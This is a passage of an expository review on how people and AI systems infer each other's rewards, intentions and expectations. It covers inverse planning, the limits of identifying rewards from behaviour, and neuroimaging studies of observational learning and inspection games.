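# How people and AI agents infer each other's rewards, intentions and expectations

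## What is inferred, and how it is calculated

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to another agent and to predict its behaviour from them. People use it with each other when they drive or play cards, and machines that work among people need some version of it too. Langley, Cirstea and colleagues (2022) point out in *Theory of Mind and Preference Learning at the Interface of Cognitive Science* that a self-driving car has to predict what drivers and pedestrians will do. People in turn need some idea of what the machine is trying to do. Neither can observe the other's beliefs, desires or intentions directly, so each has to infer them from the other's behaviour, some knowledge of the situation, and its own assumptions about how agents turn wants into actions.

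Several fields began studying this problem separately. Psychologists took the term "theory of mind" from a paper that asked whether a chimpanzee has one. Economists have worked since the 1970s on recovering people's preferences from their choices. In 2000 the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced inverse reinforcement learning, which infers hidden rewards from observed actions by assuming that the actions pursue reward. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey the economic and machine-learning work. They find that the two fields have converged on similar equations and that both face the problem that many different rewards can explain the same behaviour.

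### Reward, intention and expectation

A rescuer searching a burning building turns left at a fork in the corridor. His teammate, a few metres behind, has to decide which way to go. What can she infer from his turn?

He may want what lies on the left, perhaps because he heard a voice there. That is a reward, the numerical value an agent places on an outcome. It may differ from the points or money on offer, and in a team an agent may value its own payoff, the team's or both. Or he may be keeping to an agreement, made over the radio, to take the left side. That is an intention, which is what an agent is set on doing or bringing about, including whether it means to cooperate or compete. Or he may have no interest in the left itself and simply expect her to go right. An expectation is what an agent believes will happen, especially what it believes the other agent will do.

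All three explanations fit his left turn, but they predict different behaviour afterwards. Suppose she follows him to the left. If he was counting on her to cover the right, he now has a reason to turn back. If he heard a voice, he keeps going and is probably glad of the help. If he was honouring an agreement, he also keeps going, but may ask her what she is doing. He will eventually surprise a teammate who has guessed the wrong explanation, even if she predicted the first turn correctly.

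Expectations can also nest. If he goes left because he thinks she expects it of him, he acts on a second-order belief, a belief about what another agent believes. (How many such steps people take is the question of recursion depth.)

### From goals to actions, and back again

In inverse planning, an observer infers an agent's goals and beliefs by asking which ones would have made the agent's actions sensible. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum proposed it in *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009) as a model of how people understand each other's actions. It needs a rule for predicting how an agent with a given goal would act, and a rule for reversing that prediction to infer the goal from the actions.

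The usual choice for the forward part is the softmax choice rule, which assumes that agents choose better options more often but not always:

P(action) ∝ exp(β × value of the action)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and the parameter β sets how reliably the agent picks the better option. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it comes ever closer to always choosing the best. Bayes' rule does the reversing:

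P(goal | action) ∝ P(action | goal) × P(goal)

In words, a goal becomes more credible to the extent that it made the action likely, starting from how credible it was beforehand.

Suppose the rescuer is heading for either room A or room B, and the teammate thinks the two equally likely. Turning left is worth 3 to a rescuer heading for A and 1 to one heading for B, and these values are reversed for turning right. With β = 1, a rescuer heading for A turns left with probability e³/(e³ + e¹), which is 0.88, and one heading for B turns left with probability 0.12. Because the teammate started with even odds, the probability of A after one left turn is also 0.88. If the rescuer turns left again at a second fork with the same values, the teammate updates with the same probabilities, and the probability of A rises to 0.98.

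With β = 0.5, the probability of A is 0.73 after one left turn and 0.88 after two. The less reliable the teammate thinks he is, the more evidence she needs to reach a conclusion. The result also depends on her initial beliefs. If she had thought B nine times as likely as A at the start, one left turn at β = 1 would have raised the probability of A only to 0.45.

The softmax rule treats choices as partly random, whereas a perfectly rational agent with full information would normally have one best action and take it every time. Rawat and Rust explain that economists attribute the apparent randomness to the observer seeing only part of what the chooser sees. On this view, the rescuer may be choosing perfectly well, based on a draught or a noise that the teammate missed.

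Inferring people's rewards, rather than only recording what they do, helps predict how they will behave when circumstances change. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars heavily. The tax had varied so little that past data gave little indication of what a cut would do. Economists instead estimated what car owners value under the existing tax and used this to calculate how they would behave under a different one. Inferred rewards can likewise help predict where a teammate will go in a building whose corridors keep filling with smoke. The method also works on a large scale. Researchers inferred route preferences from 110 million trips on Google Maps, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%.

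### A wrong belief looks like a different goal

The calculation above assumed that the rescuer knows the building. Suppose instead that a rescuer bound for B might wrongly believe that the right-hand way is blocked. The teammate puts the probability of this mistake at 0.5, and a rescuer who makes it always turns left. A rescuer bound for B then turns left with probability 0.56 instead of 0.12, and the probability that a rescuer who has turned left once is bound for A drops from 0.88 to 0.61.

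More left turns do not help if the mistaken belief persists, because a rescuer who wants A and one who wants B but thinks the right is blocked would both keep turning left. After a second left turn, the probability of A stays at about 0.60, whereas it would have risen to 0.98 if he could not have been mistaken. The first left turn does lower the probability that he wants B and knows the right-hand way is open, from 0.25 to 0.04. So the teammate has learned something about goal and belief jointly, but little about either alone. To separate them she needs a different kind of evidence, such as whether he could have seen the right-hand corridor.

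Competence causes the same problem. Suppose a rescuer wants B but chooses the worse direction as reliably as a competent rescuer chooses the better one. He turns left with probability 0.88, the same as a competent rescuer who wants A. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this. They split an agent into a reward function and a "planner", the procedure that converts rewards into behaviour, including any biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. Even knowing exactly what a person would do in every situation is therefore not enough to determine their reward function.

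Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour does not reveal what he wants, because some of the simplest explanations are absurd. In one, the person wants nothing and just acts this way. In another, he wants only to perform exactly the actions he performs. If the signs of both the reward and the planner are reversed, the person hates everything he appears to like, and this explanation is about as simple as the sensible one. The argument is partly informal, since simplicity depends on the language used to write the explanation. Still, it is hard to avoid the conclusion that behaviour determines rewards only given assumptions about the agent's beliefs and competence, and that those assumptions have to come from somewhere other than the behaviour. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines the related problem of how much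 behaviour leaves uncertain about an agent's model of the world, and therefore about what the agent might do once its environment changes.

People manage these inferences in everyday life, presumably because they share many of these assumptions. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) builds some of them into an algorithm. Its agents walk through a small town looking for a place to eat, and may hold false beliefs or give in to temptation. One agent takes a long route to a vegetarian café, perhaps to avoid a doughnut shop that she knows she could not resist. But if the noodle shop on her route is closed, she may have set out for noodles without knowing it was closed. Her path alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

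In one example, an agent ends up at the doughnut shop on two occasions out of three. Under a model that allows only for random error, these choices imply that he prefers doughnuts. Under the model of Evans and colleagues, which also allows for temptation, the probability that he prefers the café is 0.59. People reasoned in a similar way. The researchers told 120 participants that an agent knew the town and showed them earlier trips to the café. The participants then rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the best explanation of an odd route. Neither inference about the agent's preference is provably right, but a system that learns what people value from what they click on or eat has to choose between such inferences.

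### How people infer beliefs and desires together

Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, measured how people handle this joint problem. Participants watched short animations in which a triangle stood for a hungry student looking for lunch on a campus with two parking spots and three possible food trucks (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican). In the key scenario, the student sees the Korean truck, walks past it and around a building, finds the Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. Viewers concluded that he likes Mexican food best and had believed the Mexican truck was behind the building. No rule of the form "people want what they walk towards" can produce this answer, because the Mexican truck never appears in the scene.

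The model treats the student as solving a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). A Markov decision process describes sequential choice by listing the possible states of the world, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and the rewards. In a POMDP, part of the state is hidden, so the agent keeps a belief (a probability for each possible state) and updates it with every observation. Here, the hidden part is which truck is in the far spot. Each truck has a value for the student, each step slightly reduces his reward, and he sees whatever is in his line of sight.

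The observer then runs this in reverse. For a single action A, with situation S, percept P, desires D, and beliefs B₀ before and B₁ after looking, the calculation is

P(B₀, B₁, D, P, S | A) ∝ P(A | B₁, D) × P(B₁ | P, B₀) × P(P | S) × P(B₀, D, S)

From right to left, the factors stand for what the observer assumed at the start, what the student could see, how this changed his beliefs, and how likely his action was given what he then believed and wanted. The action factor is the softmax rule again, with β fitted to the participants' judgements.

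In the first experiment, 16 people rated the student's desires and initial beliefs in 73 scenarios. In the second, 176 people recruited online were told the student's preferences and had to infer from his path where three food carts stood. For example, if he looks at the north spot, walks to the west one, then returns north to eat, his favourite cart must be in the west but closed, and the north cart must be his second choice. Baker and colleagues compared the full model with three cruder ones. The table gives each model's correlation with people's average judgements.

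| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Hidden carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Agent always knows the true situation | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Motion cues only, no mental states | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

A model that cannot represent a false belief predicts people's belief ratings poorly. It also predicts their desire ratings less well than the full model does, as one would expect if people infer beliefs and desires together. Simple cues, such as which way the triangle was moving, predicted the belief ratings as well as the full model did (bottom row), but their weights were fitted to those same ratings and their predictions fell into two clumps. The full model's 0.91 for desires is less impressive than it looks, because the scenarios fall into seven types, people's desire ratings hardly varied within a type, and the model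 explained almost none of the variation within types.

The researchers also left out five of the 78 scenarios they had generated, because no rational agent would have behaved that way. This is reasonable for their purpose, but it means the experiment shows only how people interpret sensible behaviour. In *Operationalizing Theories of Theory of Mind*, Gurney, Marsella and colleagues (2021) note that their simulated agents, which model everyone else as pursuing goals, settle on whichever goals fit best even when shown purely random behaviour. People may well do the same. Baker and colleagues suggest that we overestimate how rationally others act, and that this is why demonstrations of human irrationality are so striking.

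Researchers have since used versions of the lunch problem to test language models. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025) described a diner who walks towards a Japanese restaurant, then turns back and eats Chinese food. If the Japanese restaurant was closed, the route suggests that the diner prefers Japanese food; if it was open, the same route suggests no clear preference. When asked directly about the closed case, GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, gave the correct ranking a probability of only 1.2%. When the researchers had the model estimate how likely each step was under each hypothesis, then applied Bayes' rule to those estimates, the ranking's probability was 48.4% in the closed case and 0.3% in the open case. GPT-4o seems to have been able to estimate the likelihoods, but it did not combine them correctly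 without help.

### When the other side is choosing too

The student's expectations make no difference to a food truck, but they matter to another player. Game theory has terms for such situations. In a coordination game, the players' interests coincide, and the only difficulty is settling who does what. For example, two rescuers might score a point each if they cover different corridors and nothing if they take the same one. In matching pennies, the players' interests are opposed. Each of two players shows heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ.

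A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only her own. The corridor game has two obvious ones, left-right and right-left. The payoffs favour neither, so each rescuer's best move depends on what she expects the other to do. Matching pennies has a single equilibrium, in which both players choose at random with equal odds, because an opponent can exploit any habit. Rewards are common knowledge in both games, so each player has to infer only the other's next move. In matching pennies, each player also has a strong reason to keep her own move unpredictable.

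On the British television show *Golden Balls*, two players secretly choose to split or steal a pot of money. If both split, they share it. If only one steals, the thief takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. Stealing never earns less than splitting, whatever the other player does, yet about half the players split. Their rewards must include something besides the money, and Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2023) asked what observers think it is in *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind*.

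The model gives each player weights on money, on not coming out ahead of the other player, and on not coming out behind. It averages the resulting utility over what the player expects the opponent to do, then uses a softmax rule to turn it into choice probabilities. Because the show has an audience, the model also includes a concern for reputation. Players care what others will infer about those weights from their choice, so the model has to represent their second-order beliefs. Inverting the model gives a joint estimate of a player's values and expectations from one decision.

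Online observers saw one player's choice in invented rounds of the game and judged that player's motives and expectations. Their judgments matched the model's. They thought a player who split cared less about money, was more reluctant to take advantage, minded less about ending up behind, and probably expected the opponent to split too. They thought a player who stole cared more about looking like a strong competitor.

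One choice is not enough to identify a player's motives. A player who steals may be greedy, or may be an ordinary person who expects the other player to steal and hates the thought of being exploited. Observers therefore also rely on what they already believe about people. The researchers estimated the model's starting assumptions from data too, which makes its close agreement with observers less surprising. A few words of biography shifted the observers' judgements. They thought a software engineer was more anxious not to be exploited than a city councilman, even when both had split.

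A further test shows that the inferred values and expectations matter for what observers predict next. Another 1,512 observers predicted how strongly players would feel each of 20 emotions once they learned the result. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with these predictions, the full model scored 0.85. A version that could learn nothing about a player's mind from his choice scored 0.76, and a version with money as the only value scored 0.66. Houlihan and colleagues did not check whether the players actually felt or wanted what was attributed to them, so the study is evidence about how observers reason, not about how often they are right.

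### Prediction errors and brain scans

Several of those emotions depend on a prediction error, the difference between what someone expected and what happened. People also use this error to update their expectations over repeated encounters. Suppose the teammate thinks the rescuer will turn right with probability 0.5, and he does. The error is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.2, she raises her estimate by a fifth of the error, to 0.6. If he turns right again, the error is 0.4 and her estimate rises to 0.68. *Computational modelling of social cognition and behaviour* (Lockwood and Klein-Flügge, 2020) describes how social neuroscientists have used models of this type to study how people learn from watching others and form impressions of them.

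Such models yield a number for every trial, which makes them useful for brain imaging. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen, which lag nerve cell activity by a few seconds. In model-based fMRI, researchers look for brain regions whose activity follows a quantity calculated by a fitted model of behaviour. As *Computational and dynamic models in neuroimaging* describes, they formulate a model of how the brain might solve the task, fit it to the participants' choices, then use its hidden quantities to predict the response in each region. Neuroscientists have used this method to test inverse reinforcement learning in people who saw another player's choices but not the payoffs.

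Four brain regions recur in this work. The temporoparietal junction (TPJ) is above and behind each ear, where the temporal and parietal lobes meet. The medial prefrontal cortex is on the inner face of the frontal lobes, where the two hemispheres lie against each other. Its upper part is the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex (dmPFC), and its lower part, just above the eye sockets, is the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC). The ventral striatum is deep inside the brain, below and behind the frontal cortex, and receives dopamine from cells in the midbrain. Reward prediction errors typically appear in the midbrain dopamine areas or in the regions they supply. Langley and colleagues list the TPJ and the medial prefrontal cortex among the areas active in theory-of-mind tasks. *Computational methods in social neuroscience* cites a study of the right TPJ's role in updating impressions of friends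 and strangers.

A correlation between a region's activity and a quantity in a model does not prove that the region computes that quantity. The region might receive the result from elsewhere, or respond to something that rises and falls with it, such as attention or the difficulty of the choice. In the rescuer example, as long as the rescuer keeps turning right, his teammate's error is exactly one minus her estimate, so a region that tracks either will appear to track both. Experimenters have to vary the other player's behaviour enough to distinguish the two.

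Rival models can be just as hard to tell apart. *Comparative Analysis of Behavioral Models for Adaptive Learning in Changing Environments* reports that some internal quantities, including prediction errors, correlate strongly across different learning models. It concludes that earlier brain findings would probably hold even if a different model proved better. The correlation also means that such findings cannot by themselves show which model the brain uses. To determine that, researchers have to compare how well the models account for people's choices. To show that a brain region is needed for the inference, they have to disturb it, for instance with magnetic stimulation, and see whether behaviour changes.

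## Inferring rewards from choices alone: the slot-machine experiment

An observer who knows what a slot-machine player likes can learn which machines are worth playing by watching his choices, without seeing what the machines dispense. If he loves crisps and keeps returning to the left-hand machine, it probably dispenses crisps, so an observer who dislikes crisps should play a different one. In *Neural computations underlying inverse reinforcement learning in the human brain*, Collette, Pauli and colleagues (2017) tested whether people reason this way and looked for signs of this reasoning in brain scans.

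Before the scan, each of the 43 participants ranked ten foods by choosing between pairs. In the scanner, they learned the tastes of two other players by watching them make the same kind of choice. One player's tastes were close to the participant's own, and the other's were very different. An algorithm made both players' choices, but participants believed that they were watching real people by live video, and none had realized otherwise by the debriefing.

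The next part of the experiment used three slot machines, each of which dispensed the same three foods with different fixed probabilities. Neither the participant nor the player knew these probabilities at the start, but the player saw what he won and learned from it by prediction error. In each of two sessions, participants watched one of the players choose between two of the machines 100 times, and made 50 choices of their own. They never saw a payout, even from their own choices. They still had a reason to choose well, because at the end the researchers drew one of their choices at random and gave them a food from that machine to eat.

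### From a choice to a payout

The value of a machine to a player depends on what it dispenses and on how much he likes each food:

V(machine) = Σ P(food | machine) × liking(food)

His choices are evidence about V. Participants already knew his likings, so they could work backwards to the probabilities.

Exact inference is infeasible because the player's choices depend on what he has won so far, which the observer cannot see. She would have to consider every series of winnings he might have had, and with three possible foods on each of 100 trials, there are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ of them. Collette and colleagues therefore used a shortcut. Whenever the player chooses a machine, the model shifts its estimate of that machine towards the foods he likes and its estimate of the machine he passed over towards the foods he dislikes. It does not change its estimate of the third machine, which was not on offer.

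Suppose the player likes crisps best, then raisins, then chocolate, and the observer starts by giving each food a probability of 1/3 on every machine. The player then chooses machine A over machine C. The model multiplies A's probabilities by, say, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. The results are rescaled to add up to 1, giving 0.50 for crisps, 0.33 for raisins and 0.17 for chocolate. For C, the model applies the multipliers in reverse order, which gives 0.17, 0.33 and 0.50. The researchers did not know how strongly people update, so they estimated the multipliers from the data.

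When her turn comes, the observer replaces the other player's preferences in the formula with her own. If she prefers chocolate, she has a reason to play C, even though she has only seen him avoid it.

### Why the middle machine matters

There are simpler ways to get the same result. An observer could ignore the food and learn only which machines the player tends to choose. In the imitation model, each machine has a value V between 0 and 1, which rises whenever the player chooses it. Pure imitation would be disastrous after watching someone with opposite tastes, so the researchers let the model turn the values upside down:

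V(self) = (1 − θ) × V + θ × (1 − V)

When θ = 0 the observer copies the player, and when θ = 1 she does the opposite. In another version of the model, a machine's value also falls when the player passes it over. In another rival model, the observer learns how the player ranks the machines, again without working out what they dispense.

Reversed imitation correctly predicts the best and worst machines, so those choices do little to distinguish the models. The middle machine is more useful. If its value to the player is 0.5, the formula gives 0.5 for any θ, and the machine stays halfway between the others. An observer who has worked out what the machines contain has no reason to value it halfway. For example, suppose A dispenses crisps, raisins and chocolate with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, B with 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, and C with 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. The player values the foods at 3, 2 and 1.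 Two observers both value chocolate at 3 and crisps at 1, but one values raisins at 2.8 and the other at 1.2.

| Machine | Value to the player | To an observer who likes raisins | To an observer who is cool on raisins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.6 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| B | 2.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| C | 1.4 | 2.8 | 2.4 |

The raisin lover should play B almost as readily as C, while the other observer should treat B as nearly as bad as A. Participants did differ widely in how often they chose the middle machine after watching the player whose tastes differed from their own, and the inverse reinforcement learning model captured these differences much better than the imitation model did. It also fit behaviour best overall with both players, and for almost every participant. When the researchers simulated choices from each of the two main models, their method correctly identified which model had produced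 them.

Participants learned a good deal from watching. Collette and colleagues compared how often participants chose the machines that were best, middling and worst for themselves with how often the player chose those that were best, middling and worst for him. The rank correlation was 0.7 for the player with similar tastes and 0.6 for the player with dissimilar tastes, a small difference that only just reached significance on a one-tailed test. Participants chose their own best machine equally often in both cases, but after watching the dissimilar player they chose the worst machine more often and the middle one less. If they had been sloppily reversing his choices, they should have chosen the best machine less often and the middle one just as often.

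The model may have won partly because it was more flexible. Collette and colleagues acknowledge that its fitted multipliers, which are supposed to describe how beliefs change, can also absorb differences in how much people like the middle food. The imitation models had no such freedom, and an extra parameter for the middle machine might have closed some of the gap. A harder test would be to introduce new machines, watched in a separate session, and ask participants to choose between new and old. Someone who knows roughly what each machine dispenses could do this easily, but an imitator could not, because her values only reflect how often a machine was chosen over the alternatives at the time. The researchers predict this result but did not test it.

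### Whose value the brain signal follows

While a participant watches the player decide, her brain might represent the machine's value to him or its value to her. These values can't be distinguished when the player is like-minded, but they move in opposite directions with the unlike player. In that case, activity in a region that tracks the machine's value to her should correlate negatively with its value to him.

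In both cases, activity in the dmPFC rose about equally strongly with the machine's value to the player. Collette and colleagues found no region that followed the machine's value to the observers themselves while they were watching. But when observers chose for themselves after watching the unlike player, an area further forward in the medial prefrontal cortex followed the value of their choices to themselves. This fits the idea that people first work out what a machine is worth to someone else and convert it to their own terms only when they need to, although failing to find a signal with fMRI is weak evidence that there isn't one.

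A player usually chooses the machine he values more, so a brain region that only predicted his choices would show much the same activity as one that tracked his values. The researchers therefore compared how well the two models predicted the activity. In the front part of the dmPFC, the values from inverse reinforcement learning fitted better than those from imitation. Participants with a stronger dmPFC signal for the dissimilar player's values also did better at choosing for themselves, with a correlation of 0.39, which leaves about 85% of the variation between people unexplained.

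Other regions responded when the player's choice appeared and the observer had something to learn from it. The researchers measured the size of the update by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the estimate stays the same and grows as the new probabilities depart from the old:

D = Σ P(new) × log(P(new) / P(old))

In the example above, the player's first choice of A gives an update of 0.087. A second choice of A gives only 0.057, because the observer already partly expects crisps. Activity in the TPJ and the neighbouring posterior superior temporal sulcus, a groove along the side of the brain, tracked the size of the update. So did activity in the dorsal striatum and the pre-supplementary motor area, which earlier studies had linked to learning the value of one's own actions. The signals were similar for both players. Prediction errors from the imitation model did not match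 activity in any region at the same statistical threshold. The strength of the TPJ signal did not predict how well participants chose.

### When the goal is the unknown

The researchers taught participants each player's tastes and checked that they had learned them, so participants only had to infer the payouts. People rarely have this advantage. With a teammate, we usually have to infer what he wants. We can often see what an action will bring about, but we don't know whether he wanted that result. Machines meant to infer what people want from what they do have the same problem. If a person's wants and the payouts are both unknown, choices alone cannot separate them, as with the rescuer's goal and his beliefs about the building.

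In *Neuro-computational account of arbitration between imitation and emulation during human observational learning*, a preprint of a paper published in 2020, Charpentier, Iigaya and O'Doherty (2019) studied how people infer rewards from another person's choices alone. Their slot machines dispensed green, blue and red tokens in proportions displayed on each machine. Only one colour was worth anything at a time, and it changed without warning. Participants watched videos of another player, knowing that he had been told the valuable colour and always made the best choice. They could either infer the colour from his choices or copy him. One of the three machines was unavailable on each trial, so the machine he had just chosen was not always the best one for the participant.

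People both copied and inferred goals. A model that mixed the two strategies, and gave more weight to goal inference when it was more reliable, predicted 76.5% of the choices of participants whose data had not been used to fit it. Copying alone predicted 71.3%, and goal inference alone 68.3%. Goal inference did better than copying on another measure of fit, so it is hard to say which strategy matters more, but the mixture fit better than either one on both measures. Each study had 30 participants, and the second, whose analysis the researchers had registered in advance, gave nearly the same results.

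When the valuable colour changed often, the player's past choices soon went out of date, and people relied more on goal inference. When the machines' token proportions were closer together, it was harder to work out the best choice from the goal, and people copied more. In the first study, the average weight on goal inference was 0.60 where conditions favoured it most and 0.47 where they favoured it least, a fairly modest difference. Collette and colleagues had compared pure strategies with each other, so their participants may also have copied some of the time.

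The scan results only partly match those of the slot-machine study. Activity in the pre-supplementary motor area and dorsal striatum again tracked the size of the update to the inferred goal, and this time activity in the dmPFC did too. All three results held up in the second study. Activity in the left TPJ instead tracked how reliable goal inference currently was. The first study also found this in the right TPJ, but the second did not confirm it there, nor did it confirm any of the signals tied to the reliability of copying. The TPJ seems to be involved in learning about other people from their choices, but it is not yet clear which quantity it represents.

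If goal inference takes more effort than copying, people might save it for occasions when a lot is at stake. Levy, Roberts-Gaal and Cushman tested this on 226 people with a fishing game in *No Evidence for Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Social Learning Strategies* (2025). Boats replaced the slot machines, fish replaced the tokens, and a "virtual mentor" who always knew which fish was valuable replaced the other player. Each block began with a sequence designed to distinguish copying from goal inference. The mentor first took a boat with a 20% chance of catching the valuable fish, because the only alternative had no chance. He then took a boat with an 80% chance, and then the 20% boat again for the same reason as before. Participants then had to choose between the 20% boat and the 80% boat. Someone who copies the mentor would take the 20% boat, which he had chosen more often and more recently,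 while someone who had inferred which fish he wanted would take the 80% boat.

Participants took the better boat 62% of the time. Their choices over the whole game best fitted a mixture of goal inference and simply copying the mentor's most recent choice, ignoring earlier ones. An exploratory analysis by Charpentier and colleagues had pointed to the same mixture. Multiplying the reward by ten had no detectable effect on participants' choice of boat or on the estimated weight given to goal inference, which stayed at about 0.64. Levy and colleagues suspect that inferring the goal was so easy in their game that participants had no need to save effort on it. That seems plausible, since the game showed the odds for every boat and had only three fish.

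Devaine and Daunizeau (2017), in *Learning about and from others' prudence, impatience or laziness*, model how people learn about others' tastes that come in degrees, such as impatience. In the model, a reward R after a delay T is worth R/(1 + αT), where α measures impatience. €5 now and €10 in a week are worth the same when α is about 0.14 per day, so someone who takes the €5 probably has a higher α. An observer starts with a guess about α and revises it by Bayes' rule after every choice. She also has to estimate how reliably the other person chooses, which slows her learning. A surprising choice might mean that he is more impatient than she thought, or that he made a mistake. The further his tastes are from her first guess, the more of his behaviour she attributes to error, and her estimate of α never quite reaches the true value.

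The observer's first guess about another person's attitude to delay or risk leans towards her own. Devaine and Daunizeau argue that this is reasonable when she knows little else, because her own attitude is evidence about what suits their shared environment. For the same reason, they argue, she should shift her own attitude a little towards that of the person she is watching. They report both biases in people who predicted the choices of artificial agents impersonating humans.

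### Learning what someone else expects

Even if an observer knows another person's tastes and the payouts, she may not know what he believes about his chances. Suzuki, Harasawa and colleagues (2012) studied this case in *Learning to Simulate Others' Decisions*. Their 36 participants predicted another player's choices between two symbols, one of which paid out more often. The points on offer for each symbol varied from trial to trial and were always visible. The researchers told participants that the other player was a previous participant, but it was a learning algorithm. After each prediction, participants saw the player's choice and which symbol had paid out, so they could keep a running estimate p of how likely the player thought symbol A was to pay.

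They could correct this estimate in two ways. If A pays out, he will presumably think better of it, and the correction is the reward prediction error, 1 − p (or 0 − p if it does not pay). His choice is informative as well. Suppose the observer thought there was a 0.3 chance that he would choose A, and he chooses it. The action prediction error is 0.7, which suggests that he thinks better of A than she had supposed. Suzuki and colleagues' model converts the action error to the same scale as the reward error and uses both:

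p ← p + η₁ × reward error + η₂ × action error

where η₁ and η₂ are learning rates. The two errors can pull in opposite directions, for example when he makes an unexpected choice and it does not pay. The model with both errors predicted 93% of participants' responses and fitted better than a model with either one alone.

Participants did not simply assume that the other player was like them. When they played for themselves, 23 of the 36 avoided risk, preferring the symbol that paid out more often even when the other offered a better average return. Only three predicted that the other player would avoid risk, and he was indifferent to it. In a separate experiment, 22 people also successfully predicted the choices of a player who avoided risk. These results may still be consistent with Devaine and Daunizeau, whose observers start by assuming that others share their tastes but can revise that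 assumption. However, Suzuki and colleagues' model held the other player's attitude to risk fixed, so it does not explain how participants learned what it was.

In the scans, the reward error for the other player appeared only in the vmPFC, in the same area that tracked participants' reward errors when they played for themselves. The action error appeared in the dmPFC, the TPJ and the outer side of the frontal lobe. People thus seem to model someone else's decisions using some of the brain processes behind their own, and to correct that model by watching what the other person does. Participants in the slot-machine experiment could correct their model only from the player's choices, since they never saw what he won. In Suzuki and colleagues' experiment, participants' predictions did not affect the player they watched.

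## Expecting what others expect: inspection, stag hunt and trust games

The players in the slot-machine experiments had no reason to care what the people watching them believed. *Theory of Mind: Did Evolution Fool Us?* (Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau, 2014) points out that "I think that you think" reasoning arises only when people can influence each other. For example, if an employer checks on an employee only when she expects him to be idle, he benefits from knowing what she expects.

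### Working, shirking and inspecting

The inspection game turns this situation into a contest. In each round, the employee works or shirks, and the employer inspects or doesn't. The employer wins if she inspects when he shirks or doesn't inspect when he works. Otherwise, the employee wins. As in matching pennies, the players' interests are opposed.

Hampton, Bossaerts and O'Doherty (2008), in *Neural correlates of mentalizing-related computations during strategic interactions in humans*, scanned people as they played the inspection game and modelled how they learn from round to round. In their influence model, a player tracks both the other's behaviour and how his own actions change it. They compared this model with two simpler strategies, which the review *The social brain* describes. In reinforcement learning, the employee repeats whichever action has been rewarded and need not think about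 the employer. In fictitious play, he tracks how often she inspects and chooses the best reply. The influence model gave the best account of how people played.

Hsieh, Konovalov and colleagues (2026), in *Preserved higher-order mentalising during strategic interactions after medial prefrontal cortex damage*, write the employee's update as follows, where P is his estimate of the probability that the employer will not inspect:

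P ← P + η × (first-order error) + κ × (second-order error)

The first-order error is the difference between what the employer did (1 for no inspection, 0 for inspection) and P. The second-order error is the difference between what the employee did (1 for working, 0 for shirking) and his estimate of the probability the employer gave to his working. He can base this estimate on her behaviour, since an employer who inspects often presumably expects him to shirk. The learning rates for the two errors are η and κ respectively, and if κ is zero, the model reduces to fictitious play.

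In Hsieh and colleagues' version of the game, the employee earns 50 points when he wins and nothing when he loses. Working therefore earns him 50 × (1 − P) on average and shirking 50 × P, so the advantage of working is 50 − 100P. Suppose P is 0.4. Working is better by 10 points, so he works, and the employer does inspect. The first-order error is 0 − 0.4 = −0.4. If he thinks she gave him a 0.4 chance of working, the second-order error is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. With η = 0.3 and κ = 0.1, averages from the human opponents in an earlier experiment, the new estimate is

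P = 0.4 − 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.34

A player using fictitious play would have reached 0.28. Both players conclude that the employer tends to inspect, but the influence player also thinks that, having just seen him work, she has a little less reason to inspect next time. His advantage from working again is therefore 16 points, compared with 22 for the fictitious player. With κ = 0.3 it would have been only 4. A good influence player works until the employer is about to inspect less, then shirks, and returns to work before she realises. A fictitious player makes the same changes late, because he waits for her behaviour to change first.

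In Hampton and colleagues' scans, activity in the medial prefrontal cortex tracked the reward a player could expect after accounting for his influence on the opponent. Activity in the posterior superior temporal sulcus, next to the TPJ, tracked the difference between his expected and actual influence. The activity of the two regions was more closely correlated when the second was more active. In a Caltech announcement of the study, O'Doherty suggests that the superior temporal sulcus sends the medial prefrontal cortex a signal to refine its expectations. That is a natural reading, but a correlation between two regions does not show which one influences the other.

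### Disrupting the brain regions

In 2017, Hill and colleagues used magnetic stimulation to disrupt the right TPJ of people playing the inspection game. Hsieh and colleagues take the results to show that the right TPJ is the core region for this kind of reasoning, especially the influence update. The medial prefrontal cortex seemed to have related but different roles, such as representing the other player's strategy and bringing social information into decisions about value.

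Hsieh and colleagues studied people with lasting damage to the medial prefrontal cortex, the region where Hampton and colleagues had found signals of expected reward. They compared 33 such patients with 16 patients who had damage elsewhere and 73 healthy people. All played 150 rounds as the employee. The researchers introduced them to a confederate posing as a fellow participant and told them that this person was the employer. In fact, an algorithm made the employer's choices, using its own influence model. No participant reported any suspicion.

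Such staging matters because people's brains respond differently when they think they are playing a human. *The role of social cognition in decision making* describes an experiment in which participants believed they were playing sometimes against a person and sometimes against a computer choosing at random. The play was identical in both cases, but the medial prefrontal cortex and other regions linked to theory of mind were more active when participants thought their opponent was human.

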